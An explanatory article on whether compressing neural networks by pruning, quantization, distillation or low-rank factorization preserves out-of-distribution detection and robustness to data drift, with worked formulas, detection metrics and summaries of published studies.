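# Does compressing a neural network preserve its out-of-distribution detection and robustness to data drift?

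## What are compression, out-of-distribution detection and data drift?

Model compression makes a neural network smaller or reduces the resources needed to run it, while keeping most of its accuracy. Engineers use it when a network that runs well in a data centre is too large, too slow or uses too much power for a phone, a camera or hospital equipment. They mostly judge the result by its accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and robustness to data drift concern how a network behaves when its inputs do not resemble the training data.

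Suppose a hospital trains a network to tell tumour from healthy tissue in small patches of microscope slides. It compresses the network to fit a device beside the microscope, confirms that accuracy on its own slides has barely changed, and sends the device to a laboratory with a different stain and scanner. The new slides show the same two classes in slightly different colours, and the network may mislabel more of them. Data drift is any change like this in the input data between training and use, and the network's robustness to it is how much accuracy it keeps. The laboratory may also feed in tissue that belongs to neither class, such as a different organ. The network can only label this tissue "tumour" or "healthy", so a separate check, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is needed to flag it as unfamiliar. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned the change of hospital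 into a benchmark task, Camelyon17-WILDS.

### Four ways to shrink a network

A classifier network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The activations before the last layer, called features, serve as a compact description of the input. The dense model is the network before compression, with all its weights in full precision. *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026) sorts most compression methods into pruning, quantization, low-rank factorization and knowledge distillation.

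Pruning removes weights. The commonest rule, the magnitude criterion, picks a threshold t and keeps only the weights that exceed it in absolute value:

W′_ij = W_ij if |W_ij| > t, and 0 otherwise.

Pruning the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.02 with a magnitude threshold of 0.1 removes −0.05 and −0.02, so the sparsity, the share of weights removed, is 50%. This is unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero and leaves the matrix the same shape. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) gives a corresponding criterion, which sums the absolute weights in each row or other group and removes the groups with the smallest sums. The remaining matrix is smaller but still dense, so common hardware can more easily take advantage of the reduction.

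Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, applied the magnitude rule to AlexNet, an early image classifier. They trained the network, removed the weights below a threshold in each layer, and retrained the rest. This cut the network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the weights before accuracy fell. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

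Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe the standard uniform scheme, which maps a number x to an integer and back:

x_int = clamp(round(x/s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1), and then x̂ = s · (x_int − z).

Here b is the number of bits, s is the step between neighbouring values, and z is the integer that stands for zero. The clamp moves anything outside the range to the nearest end. With 4 bits, the integers run from 0 to 15. If s = 0.1 and z = 8, the weight 0.31 becomes 3 + 8 = 11 and comes back as 0.3, a rounding error of 0.01. The weight 0.93 becomes 9 + 8 = 17, which the clamp cuts to 15, and comes back as 0.7, a clipping error of 0.23. A larger step widens the range, which reduces clipping error but tends to increase rounding error. With s = 0.2, 0.93 comes back as 1.0, an error of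 0.07, and 0.31 comes back as 0.4, an error of 0.09.

Quantizing from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of four and, according to Nagel and colleagues, the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of sixteen. Engineers can quantize activations as well as weights. For example, W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

Pruning sets the small weights to zero and leaves the large ones exact, while quantization changes nearly all of them slightly. *Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two at equal nominal size, counting from a 16-bit baseline, so that 4-bit quantization matches 75% sparsity. For weights that follow a bell curve, it found a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 decibels for quantization and 5.6 for pruning. This means the total squared error is about 1% of the weights' total squared size for quantization and about 28% for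 pruning. Pruning had the smaller error only at very high compression, when a few weights were far larger than the rest. These are errors in the weights before any retraining, and they don't show how either method affects out-of-distribution detection.

Knowledge distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger teacher. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced, the student learns from the teacher's full set of class probabilities. The softmax function produces these from the logits z_i, with a temperature T that is normally 1:

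q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Logits of 8, 4 and 0 give probabilities of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003 at T = 1. At T = 4 they give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the teacher's view that the second class is likelier than the third becomes large enough to learn from. The training loss mixes this soft target with the true label y:

L = λ · T² · H(p^T, q^T) + (1 − λ) · H(y, q^1), where H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i.

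In this loss, p is the teacher's output, q is the student's, and the superscript gives the temperature. The gradients of the soft term shrink as 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft term. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1. Many later papers write the soft term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from H only by a term that does not depend on the student. Other variants train the student to match the teacher's internal features.

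Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits that made 67 test errors, and a smaller one that made 146 when trained alone. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft outputs. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test set. Soft outputs evidently carry information about inputs the small network has never seen. But the large network had trained on many threes, so this is weaker evidence about inputs that are new to both networks.

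Low-rank approximation replaces one large weight matrix by a product of thin ones. The singular value decomposition writes any m × n matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds non-negative singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … that measure how strongly the matrix acts along each. Truncation keeps the k largest:

W_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, with squared error σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + …

*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) cites the Eckart–Young theorem as the justification for this family of methods. By this theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to W in summed squared error than the one that keeps W's k largest singular values. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, keeping the largest two loses about 1% of the squared total. The theorem applies only to the error in the matrix, not to the resulting change in the network's answers. *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank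 Compression of LLM* (2026) notes that storage falls from mn numbers to (m + n)k. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at rank 100 needs 200,000 numbers instead of a million, and at rank 500 or above the method saves nothing.

### Compressing after training or during it

*Big2Small* (2026) also groups compression methods by when they are applied. Post-training compression compresses an already trained network with little or no further training. Training-time compression, which the paper calls compression-aware training, builds the smaller or coarser form into training so that the weights adapt to it.

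Quantization can be applied after or during training. Post-training quantization (PTQ) chooses the step and zero-point for a finished network, usually with a small calibration set of sample inputs. Nagel and colleagues found that this is enough in most cases to bring 8-bit networks close to full-precision accuracy. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training. It needs labelled data and more computation, and it helps mainly at lower bit widths. Low-rank methods can also truncate the matrices of a finished network or act during training. *Compression-aware Training of Neural Networks using Frank-Wolfe* (2022) describes penalizing the sum of the singular values during training so that little remains to truncate. Pruning traditionally included retraining, but Kuzmin and colleagues point out that post-training versions have appeared because retraining a large language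 model is so costly.

Distillation puts the student model through a full training run, so the student behaves more like a model compressed during training, although *Big2Small* lists distillation under post-training methods.

When a study prunes a network and then retrains it, a change in detection could come from having fewer weights or from the extra training on familiar data. Engineers also combine methods, for instance by distilling a network and then quantizing it, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the order affects the result.

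### How a detector flags an input

Nearly all the detectors in question compute a score S(x) for each input, which is higher for inputs that look familiar, and flag the input if S(x) is below a threshold λ. Engineers typically set λ using only familiar data, so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The detectors differ in how they compute the score.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest class probability the network outputs:

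S_MSP(x) = max_i exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j), where f_i is the logit for class i.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline. They also showed that it shouldn't be read as the literal probability of being right, since a digit classifier given random noise had an average confidence of 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits tended to score even higher. Detection needs only the ordering of the scores. It doesn't require calibration, which means that predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

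The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which MSP discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i/T),

and use −E(x) as the familiarity score. Compare logits of 8, 4 and 0 with logits of 4, 0 and −4. MSP is 0.982 for both. Negative energy at T = 1 is 8.02 for the first and 4.02 for the second. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real images: a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one got maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The score has its own weakness. As *TriScore* (2026) notes, some classes receive larger logits across the board for reasons left over from training, and the raw energy mixes that bias with real evidence about the input.

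Nearest-neighbour distance ignores the logits and looks at the features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector φ(x) to length one, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and measure how far it lies from its k-th closest neighbour among the training inputs:

S_kNN(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖.

An input far from all the training data gets a low score. The method has to store the training features, which come to 25.6 million numbers for 50,000 images with 512 features each. That is a lot of memory for a device that needs a compressed network.

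These formulas show how compression can disturb detection without changing accuracy. If compression lowers every logit by 2, the predicted class and MSP stay the same, but negative energy falls by 2 for every input, so a threshold chosen on the dense model may flag familiar inputs as out-of-distribution. Compression could also change the features without changing the predicted class.

### Measuring a detector

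The usual measure of detection performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random familiar input gets a more familiar-looking score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose higher scores mean more familiar, and four familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while four unfamiliar ones score 0.75, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The familiar inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all four unfamiliar ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than all but the one at 0.75. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

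AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working device uses only one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. With only four familiar inputs, all four must pass, so the threshold is 0.6. The unfamiliar input at 0.75 also passes, so FPR95 is 25%.

AUPR-out is the area under the precision-recall curve when unfamiliar inputs are the ones to be detected, a convention that *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) sets out. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are flagged. In the example, the first three unfamiliar inputs can be caught without false alarms, so precision stays at 1. Catching the fourth means also flagging the familiar inputs at 0.6 and 0.7, and precision drops to 4/6. The average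 precision over the four is about 0.92. If there were ten times as many familiar inputs with the same scores, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AUPR-out would fall to about 0.79, because catching the fourth unfamiliar input would mean twenty false alarms. AUPR-out values are therefore not comparable between test sets with different proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

One measure can also improve while another worsens. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a classifier of small colour photographs, using street-number images as the unfamiliar set, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% but AUROC worsened from 91.9% to 91.0%.

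The choice of score can affect detection as much as the choice of network. In Sun and colleagues' tests on one classifier with 94.2% accuracy, average FPR95 was 57.7% with MSP, 38.0% with energy and 29.2% with nearest neighbours. Energy beat nearest neighbours on two of the five unfamiliar datasets, both collections of scene photographs. So a claim that compression harms detection is always about a particular combination of network, score and unfamiliar inputs.

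### What changes when data drift

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways that call for opposite responses. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different, but the classes and their relation to the inputs stay the same. Under semantic shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, inputs belong to classes the model never learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. Its examples are a system that encounters a bicycle without having learned that category (semantic shift) and a system that has to work at night (covariate shift). In medicine, according to *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), covariate shift often comes from differences between centres and patient groups, including differences in how images are acquired and processed.

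According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the mainstream view is that a model should classify correctly under covariate shift and raise a flag under semantic shift. They allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the model to reject anything that deviates from its training data. If the tumour device receives slides from the new laboratory that show ordinary tissue in unusual colours, one hospital may want a diagnosis and another a warning, so they would judge the same detector differently. Existing detectors tend to give the warning. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that they rely heavily on appearance and easily mistake familiar classes in a new style for unfamiliar ones.

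DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, uses the term drift detection for checking whether a batch of incoming data, taken together, still matches the training data. This differs from flagging single inputs. One standard test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of some quantity in the two datasets. It would probably miss three bizarre slides in a batch of a thousand, but it might detect a scanner that makes every slide slightly brighter, even if no single slide looks odd. Drift monitoring can also detect label shift, where the classes become more or less common. Concept drift, where the right label for a given input changes, is harder to detect from the inputs alone.

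Some stream monitors track the model's uncertainty instead of the raw inputs. Compression alone can change that uncertainty, so an operator who compares a compressed model's outputs with a baseline from the dense model might infer drift when the data have not changed.

Many papers use "OOD robustness" or "OOD performance" to mean accuracy under drift, and never test a detector. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), for instance, counts a model as OOD-robust if it is highly accurate on ordinary data and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted data. A model that falls from 95% to 80% keeps only 84% of its accuracy and fails, even if it is good at detecting that inputs are unusual. Koh and colleagues likewise use "out-of-distribution performance" for how well a model does its ordinary task on shifted data. The most reliable way to tell which property a paper measured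 is to check the metric. AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR computed on familiar against unfamiliar inputs measure detection, while accuracy on shifted inputs measures robustness.

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) quantized networks that match images with text. They found that lower precision could improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs but reduce accuracy under covariate shift.

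## What would count as preserving detection and robustness?

Whether compression preserves detection or robustness depends on what has to stay the same, because a compressed model can match the dense model in one respect and differ in another. The loosest standard requires only the same average metric, such as AUROC or accuracy on drifted data. A stricter standard compares that metric between models with equal accuracy on ordinary data. A still stricter one requires the compressed model to behave the same as the dense model at the threshold chosen for the dense model. The strictest requires it to flag the same individual inputs.

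### The same average metric

Many compression papers don't test even this much. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that researchers usually validate a compressed language model by showing that its accuracy on standard benchmarks has barely changed. That would be enough if other properties rose and fell with benchmark performance.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared 17 compressed versions of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, made by pruning, quantization or distillation. For each version, it calculated how much of the uncompressed model's benchmark performance remained, and how much of its score on each of six kinds of reliability. The rank correlation between the two is 1 when both put the versions in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness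 and ethics, but −0.04 for safety, which here means refusing harmful requests. Fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) showed no significant correlation either, but with 17 versions a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant, so a moderate link is still possible.

One quantized Llama model kept 99.9% of the dense model's performance on knowledge tests, but its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) fell from 87 to 37. The size of that fall is uncertain because the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled jailbreak replies.

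The high correlation for robustness doesn't show that detection is preserved, because the robustness score averages tolerance of noisy prompts with results on three out-of-distribution datasets. One of these, ToolE, consists of requests that call for outside tools and is probably the detection test. When SmoothQuant, an 8-bit post-training method, compressed the Llama model, the ToolE score fell from 68.5 to 47.7, while the overall robustness score stayed at 98% of the dense model's. An inconsistency in the averaging seems to inflate that percentage. ToolE has half the weight among the three datasets in the other compressed models' scores, but only a third in the SmoothQuant scores. With the usual weighting, the figure would be about 94%, which would still hide most of the fall.

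ToolE scores also changed differently in the two model families. All nine compressed Llama models scored below the dense Llama model, while five of the eight compressed Qwen models scored above the dense Qwen model. One of those five was a pruned model that had lost about half of its reasoning performance, so benchmark performance would have been a poor predictor of its ToolE score.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares small language models trained from scratch with compressed larger ones on the same tests. It averages OOD detection, OOD generalization and tolerance of noise into one robustness score and gives no separate figure for detection. Pruning lowered this score for Llama-3.1-8B from 71.6% to between 47.3% and 61.0%, depending on the method. Two 4-bit quantization methods left Qwen2.5-7B at about 68%, slightly above the uncompressed model's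 67.1%. For the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, one of these two methods lowered the score from 62.4% to 53.3%, and the other left it almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues also compared models that would suit a similar device. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits, scored 67% to 69%, while four models with at most half a billion parameters, trained from scratch, scored 48% to 62%. An engineer with a fixed memory budget may therefore do better with a quantized larger model than with a small dense one, even if quantization lowered the larger model's score.

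The two studies report different results for the same model and pruning method. When SparseGPT removed two of every four neighbouring weights from Qwen-2.5-7B, the model kept 97% of its robustness score according to von Rad and colleagues, and 80% according to Lin and colleagues. The two teams pruned with different calibration text and combined the subtests differently. Whether an average metric seems preserved can therefore depend on how researchers combine the subtests.

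### The same metric at matched accuracy

Compression often lowers accuracy slightly on ordinary data. If accuracy under drift also falls, the model may have become less robust, or it may just have become slightly worse on all data.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of why the two need separating. One model gets 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and another gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. They propose comparing each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They tested 204 image classifiers, fitted a curve β to the ones trained without any special robustness technique, and defined effective robustness as the distance from that curve:

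ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary data and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted data. A model with ρ = 0 does as well under drift as its ordinary accuracy predicts.

Using ρ can reverse a conclusion about compression. Suppose dense models with 90% accuracy on ordinary data typically get 76% on drifted data, and those with 86% typically get 70%. Compression takes a model from 90% to 86% on ordinary data and from 76% to 70% on drifted data. ρ is 0 before and after, because the compressed model does as well on drifted data as a typical dense model with the same ordinary accuracy. Two other measures suggest a special weakness under drift. The gap between ordinary and drifted accuracy grows from 14 points to 16, and relative accuracy, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the dense model's on the same data, is 96% on ordinary data but 92% on drifted data. If the compressed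 model had got 66% on drifted data, ρ would be −4 points, which would be a loss of robustness.

Studies of compression still commonly use relative accuracy. For example, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared pruned and unpruned networks on the same corrupted images. This controls for the difficulty of the corruption but not for the pruned network's lower accuracy on clean images.

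Effective robustness can mislead in the other direction. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to fool a classifier, were on average 6.7 points above the curve on one set of video frames. Yet on the same frames, such networks got 8.5 points fewer right on average than the standard networks they were compared with. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the curve predicted an even worse result. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the plain difference in shifted accuracy between the modified model and the original:

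τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A compressed model could likewise have ρ = 0 or better and still make more mistakes on drifted data than the dense model it replaced. The hospital with the new scanner would care about τ. A researcher would use ρ to study whether compression has a specific effect on robustness.

This method requires a curve that fits the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that, after rescaling both axes, a straight line predicted shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy almost perfectly on many datasets. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for a recreated version of a small-photograph benchmark and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The relationship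 was less regular for wildlife photos from new cameras, where models first trained on another large dataset followed a different line from those trained from scratch. A compressed model should therefore be compared with dense models that had the same kind of training.

On some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues found this with certain kinds of added noise and with the tumour task Camelyon17-WILDS, where models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Effective robustness is of little use on the tumour task because a curve fitted to such scattered points predicts very little.

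Detection needs a similar control, since a less accurate classifier may also produce worse detection scores. Comparing the compressed network with a dense one of equal accuracy would separate the effect of lower accuracy from any effect of removing weights or reducing numerical precision.

### The same behaviour at a fixed threshold

In the earlier example, four familiar inputs scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar ones scored 0.75, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The AUROC was 0.875. An operator sets the dense model's threshold at 0.58, so all four familiar inputs pass, along with the unfamiliar one that scored 0.75.

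If compression lowers every score by 0.2, the familiar inputs score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the unfamiliar ones score 0.55, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold still at 0.58, the device rejects two of the four familiar inputs, where it used to reject none. It also rejects the one unfamiliar input it used to accept. A rise of 0.2 would be more dangerous, because the device would accept three of the four unfamiliar inputs along with every familiar one.

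AUROC stays at 0.875 throughout, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change which member of a familiar–unfamiliar pair scores higher. Nor does any other change that keeps the scores in order, such as doubling them all. FPR95 also stays the same, because researchers normally recompute its threshold for each model. With the threshold moved to 0.38, the compressed detector would behave exactly as the dense one did. A uniform shift is therefore harmless if the operator resets the threshold on familiar data, but potentially serious if they copy it from the dense model.

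Even a well-chosen threshold can work for some unfamiliar inputs and fail for others. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a detector based on MSP with one threshold, set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar photographs. It missed 4% of the unfamiliar images from a collection of everyday objects, 11% of those from a collection of scenes, and 51% of street-number images. The AUROC for the street numbers was 89.9%, even though the detector missed about half of them. This experiment involved no compression, but it means that if a compressed network matches the original at a fixed threshold on one unfamiliar dataset, that is little evidence that it will match on another.

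Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a metric that takes the threshold into account, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They plot the rates of false alarms and misses against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves, so a lower value means better separation. In the example above, however, lowering every score by 0.2 would also leave the AUTC unchanged at 0.37, because the false-alarm area would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 while the miss area would fall from 0.49 to 0.29. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the two areas separately, which would reveal the shift.

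### The same individual inputs flagged

A compressed detector can produce the same number of false alarms and misses as the original at the same threshold and still make different mistakes. Suppose compression lowers one unfamiliar input's score from 0.75 to 0.3 and raises another's from 0.3 to 0.75. The device still misses one unfamiliar input in four, but it is a different one. This matters if, for example, the device used to miss a smudged slide and now misses tissue from the wrong organ.

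The Jaccard coefficient measures this kind of agreement. If A is the set of inputs that one model flags and B the set that the other flags, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number that both flag divided by the number that at least one flags. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. An operator can calculate it without labels.

| Change to the scores | AUROC | Familiar inputs rejected at 0.58 | Unfamiliar inputs missed at 0.58 | Jaccard agreement with the dense model |
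|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 0.875 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| All lowered by 0.2 | 0.875 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Two unfamiliar inputs swapped | 0.875 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 |

A low coefficient therefore doesn't show what went wrong. The uniform shift and the swap both give 0.5, but resetting the threshold fixes only the shift. The coefficient also falls when detection improves. A compressed detector that caught everything the dense one caught, plus an equal number of other unfamiliar inputs, would score 0.5.

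*Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) applied this measure to BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, and five smaller models from the same family. Rai, Pal and Awekar trained all six to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then gave them questions about news articles. Each model flagged questions by their distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour. Agreement with BERT-large was 0.26 for BERT-base, 0.19 for BERT-medium, 0.12 for Tiny-BERT, 0.11 for BERT-mini and 0.004 for DistilBERT. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference.

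These figures are very low, but compression may not be the main cause. The study has no control pair, such as two copies of BERT-large trained with different random seeds, so it can't separate the effect of size from ordinary variation between training runs. BERT-base, the closest match, was released alongside BERT-large as a standard model in its own right. The paper also doesn't explain how the threshold was chosen, and distances in feature spaces of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The coefficient can't exceed the size of the smaller flagged set divided by that of the larger. If either DistilBERT or BERT-large flagged 250 times as many questions as the other, the coefficient could be at most 0.004. DistilBERT's agreement with the other small models was also below 0.01, which would fit a badly placed threshold.

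Hooker and colleagues' work on image classifiers shows why a control matters. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and counted the images whose most common predicted label differed from that of 30 unpruned networks. At 50% sparsity, accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but the label changed on 2,193 images, about 4% of the test set. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy almost unchanged, but the label still changed on 2,019 images. Much of the 4% may therefore be variation between groups of networks. Such variation is a harder explanation to support at 90% sparsity, where the label changed on 5,136 images.

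Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each language model with quantized versions of itself. They compared answers instead of out-of-distribution flags. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused few flips.

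The flips cancelled out because the models' confidence was lower on wrong answers. For Llama-2-70B on multiple-choice exam questions, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance reorders the options more easily when the gap is small, and one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Something similar probably happens in a detector, where inputs with scores near the threshold could cross it in both directions and the total number of flags would hardly change.

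Two models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) call a smaller model trust-equivalent to a larger one if it relies on the same parts of the input and its confidence means the same thing. They compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same. For each input, they used two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to find the three words that most influenced each model. The Jaccard overlap between the 70-billion and 7-billion models' sets of words was between 0.18 and 0.34.

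The models also differed in confidence, which affects how many inputs a fixed threshold flags. On the sentence task, the largest model gave 32% of inputs a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.9, and the smallest gave 53%. An MSP threshold of 0.9 would therefore have flagged about 68% of ordinary inputs with the largest model and 47% with the smallest. On the question task, it would have flagged fewer inputs with the largest model (25%) than with the smallest (31%). The smallest model was better calibrated than the largest on the sentence task, with an average calibration error of 0.013 against 0.110, but worse calibrated on the question task.

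The three Llama-2 models were trained separately, so none is a compressed version of another, and the study didn't test OOD detection. A shorter comparison in the same paper includes BERT-base and DistilBERT, a distilled model. Their overlap in influential words ranged from 0.30 to 0.52, depending on the task and the explanation method. DistilBERT's average calibration error was 14% higher than BERT-base's on the sentence task and the same on the question task.

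## Does pruning change how well a network flags unfamiliar inputs?

Pruning a small image classifier usually leaves detection about as good as before if the remaining weights can adapt, and sometimes improves it by a few points. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023 and comes from networks that classify tiny photographs. On larger networks, pruning without retraining has often harmed detection. Retraining reversed most of the harm, but some pruned networks were then better than the unpruned model at flagging certain kinds of unfamiliar input and worse at flagging others.

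### Eight pruning methods on one small network

*On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues, 2022) tested eight pruning methods on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each result is an average over three training runs. The unfamiliar inputs were images of street numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in different classes. The detection score was the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

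Four of the methods prune before training. SNIP, for example, gives each weight the score

s_i = |w_i · ∂L/∂w_i|,

where L is the training loss, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The score estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.02. SNIP would therefore remove the larger weight first, while the magnitude rule would remove the smaller one. GraSP and CroPit use related scores. Edge-popup is more unusual: it never trains the weights, and only learns which of the random initial ones to keep.

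Two methods prune during training. EarlyCroP applies CroPit's score early on, and iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) repeatedly trains the network, removes the smallest weights and resets the rest to their values from early in training. The last two, SNIP-After and Edge-popup-After, prune after training.

All the methods except edge-popup kept the dense network's AUROC on both unfamiliar datasets, and most methods also kept its accuracy on corrupted images. Ayle and colleagues measured the quality of the probabilities with the Brier score, a squared error, and found that it depended somewhat on when the network was pruned. Networks pruned during or after training had better Brier scores than the dense one up to 90% sparsity, and beyond that only IMP did.

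The results were worse for LeNet5, a much smaller network trained on handwritten digits. Pruning noticeably reduced its ability to flag images from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters that are black on white, unlike the white-on-black digits. A pruned network may need a new threshold for flagging inputs even if its AUROC stays the same.

### Some weights matter more for detection than for accuracy

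In another experiment, Ayle and colleagues froze the weights of a trained ResNet18 and searched for the half that would do best at a particular task. They ran the search three times with different goals. For drift, they rewarded correct answers on images with added noise. For detection, they minimized

L = H(f(X), Y) + H(f(X′), U),

where X is a batch of familiar images with labels Y, X′ is a batch of unfamiliar images, and U gives every class the same probability. The second term rewards the network for being unsure about unfamiliar images. The third goal was resistance to adversarial perturbations.

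| Half of the weights selected for | Accuracy on corrupted images | AUROC, corrupted images | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (dense network) | 66.2% | 68.4% | 90.3% |
| Drift | 70.0% | 54.5% | 78.0% |
| Detection | 64.5% | 67.3% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 68.8% | 57.3% | 77.6% |

The three subnetworks have the same sparsity and draw on the same trained weights, so their differences come from which weights the search kept. The subnetwork selected for drift was 3.8 points more accurate on corrupted images than the dense network, but its AUROC on street numbers was 12.3 points lower. An engineer who tested only accuracy under drift would have considered it an improvement. It was also nearly useless at flagging corrupted images as unfamiliar, as one might expect of a network selected to treat noisy images as ordinary.

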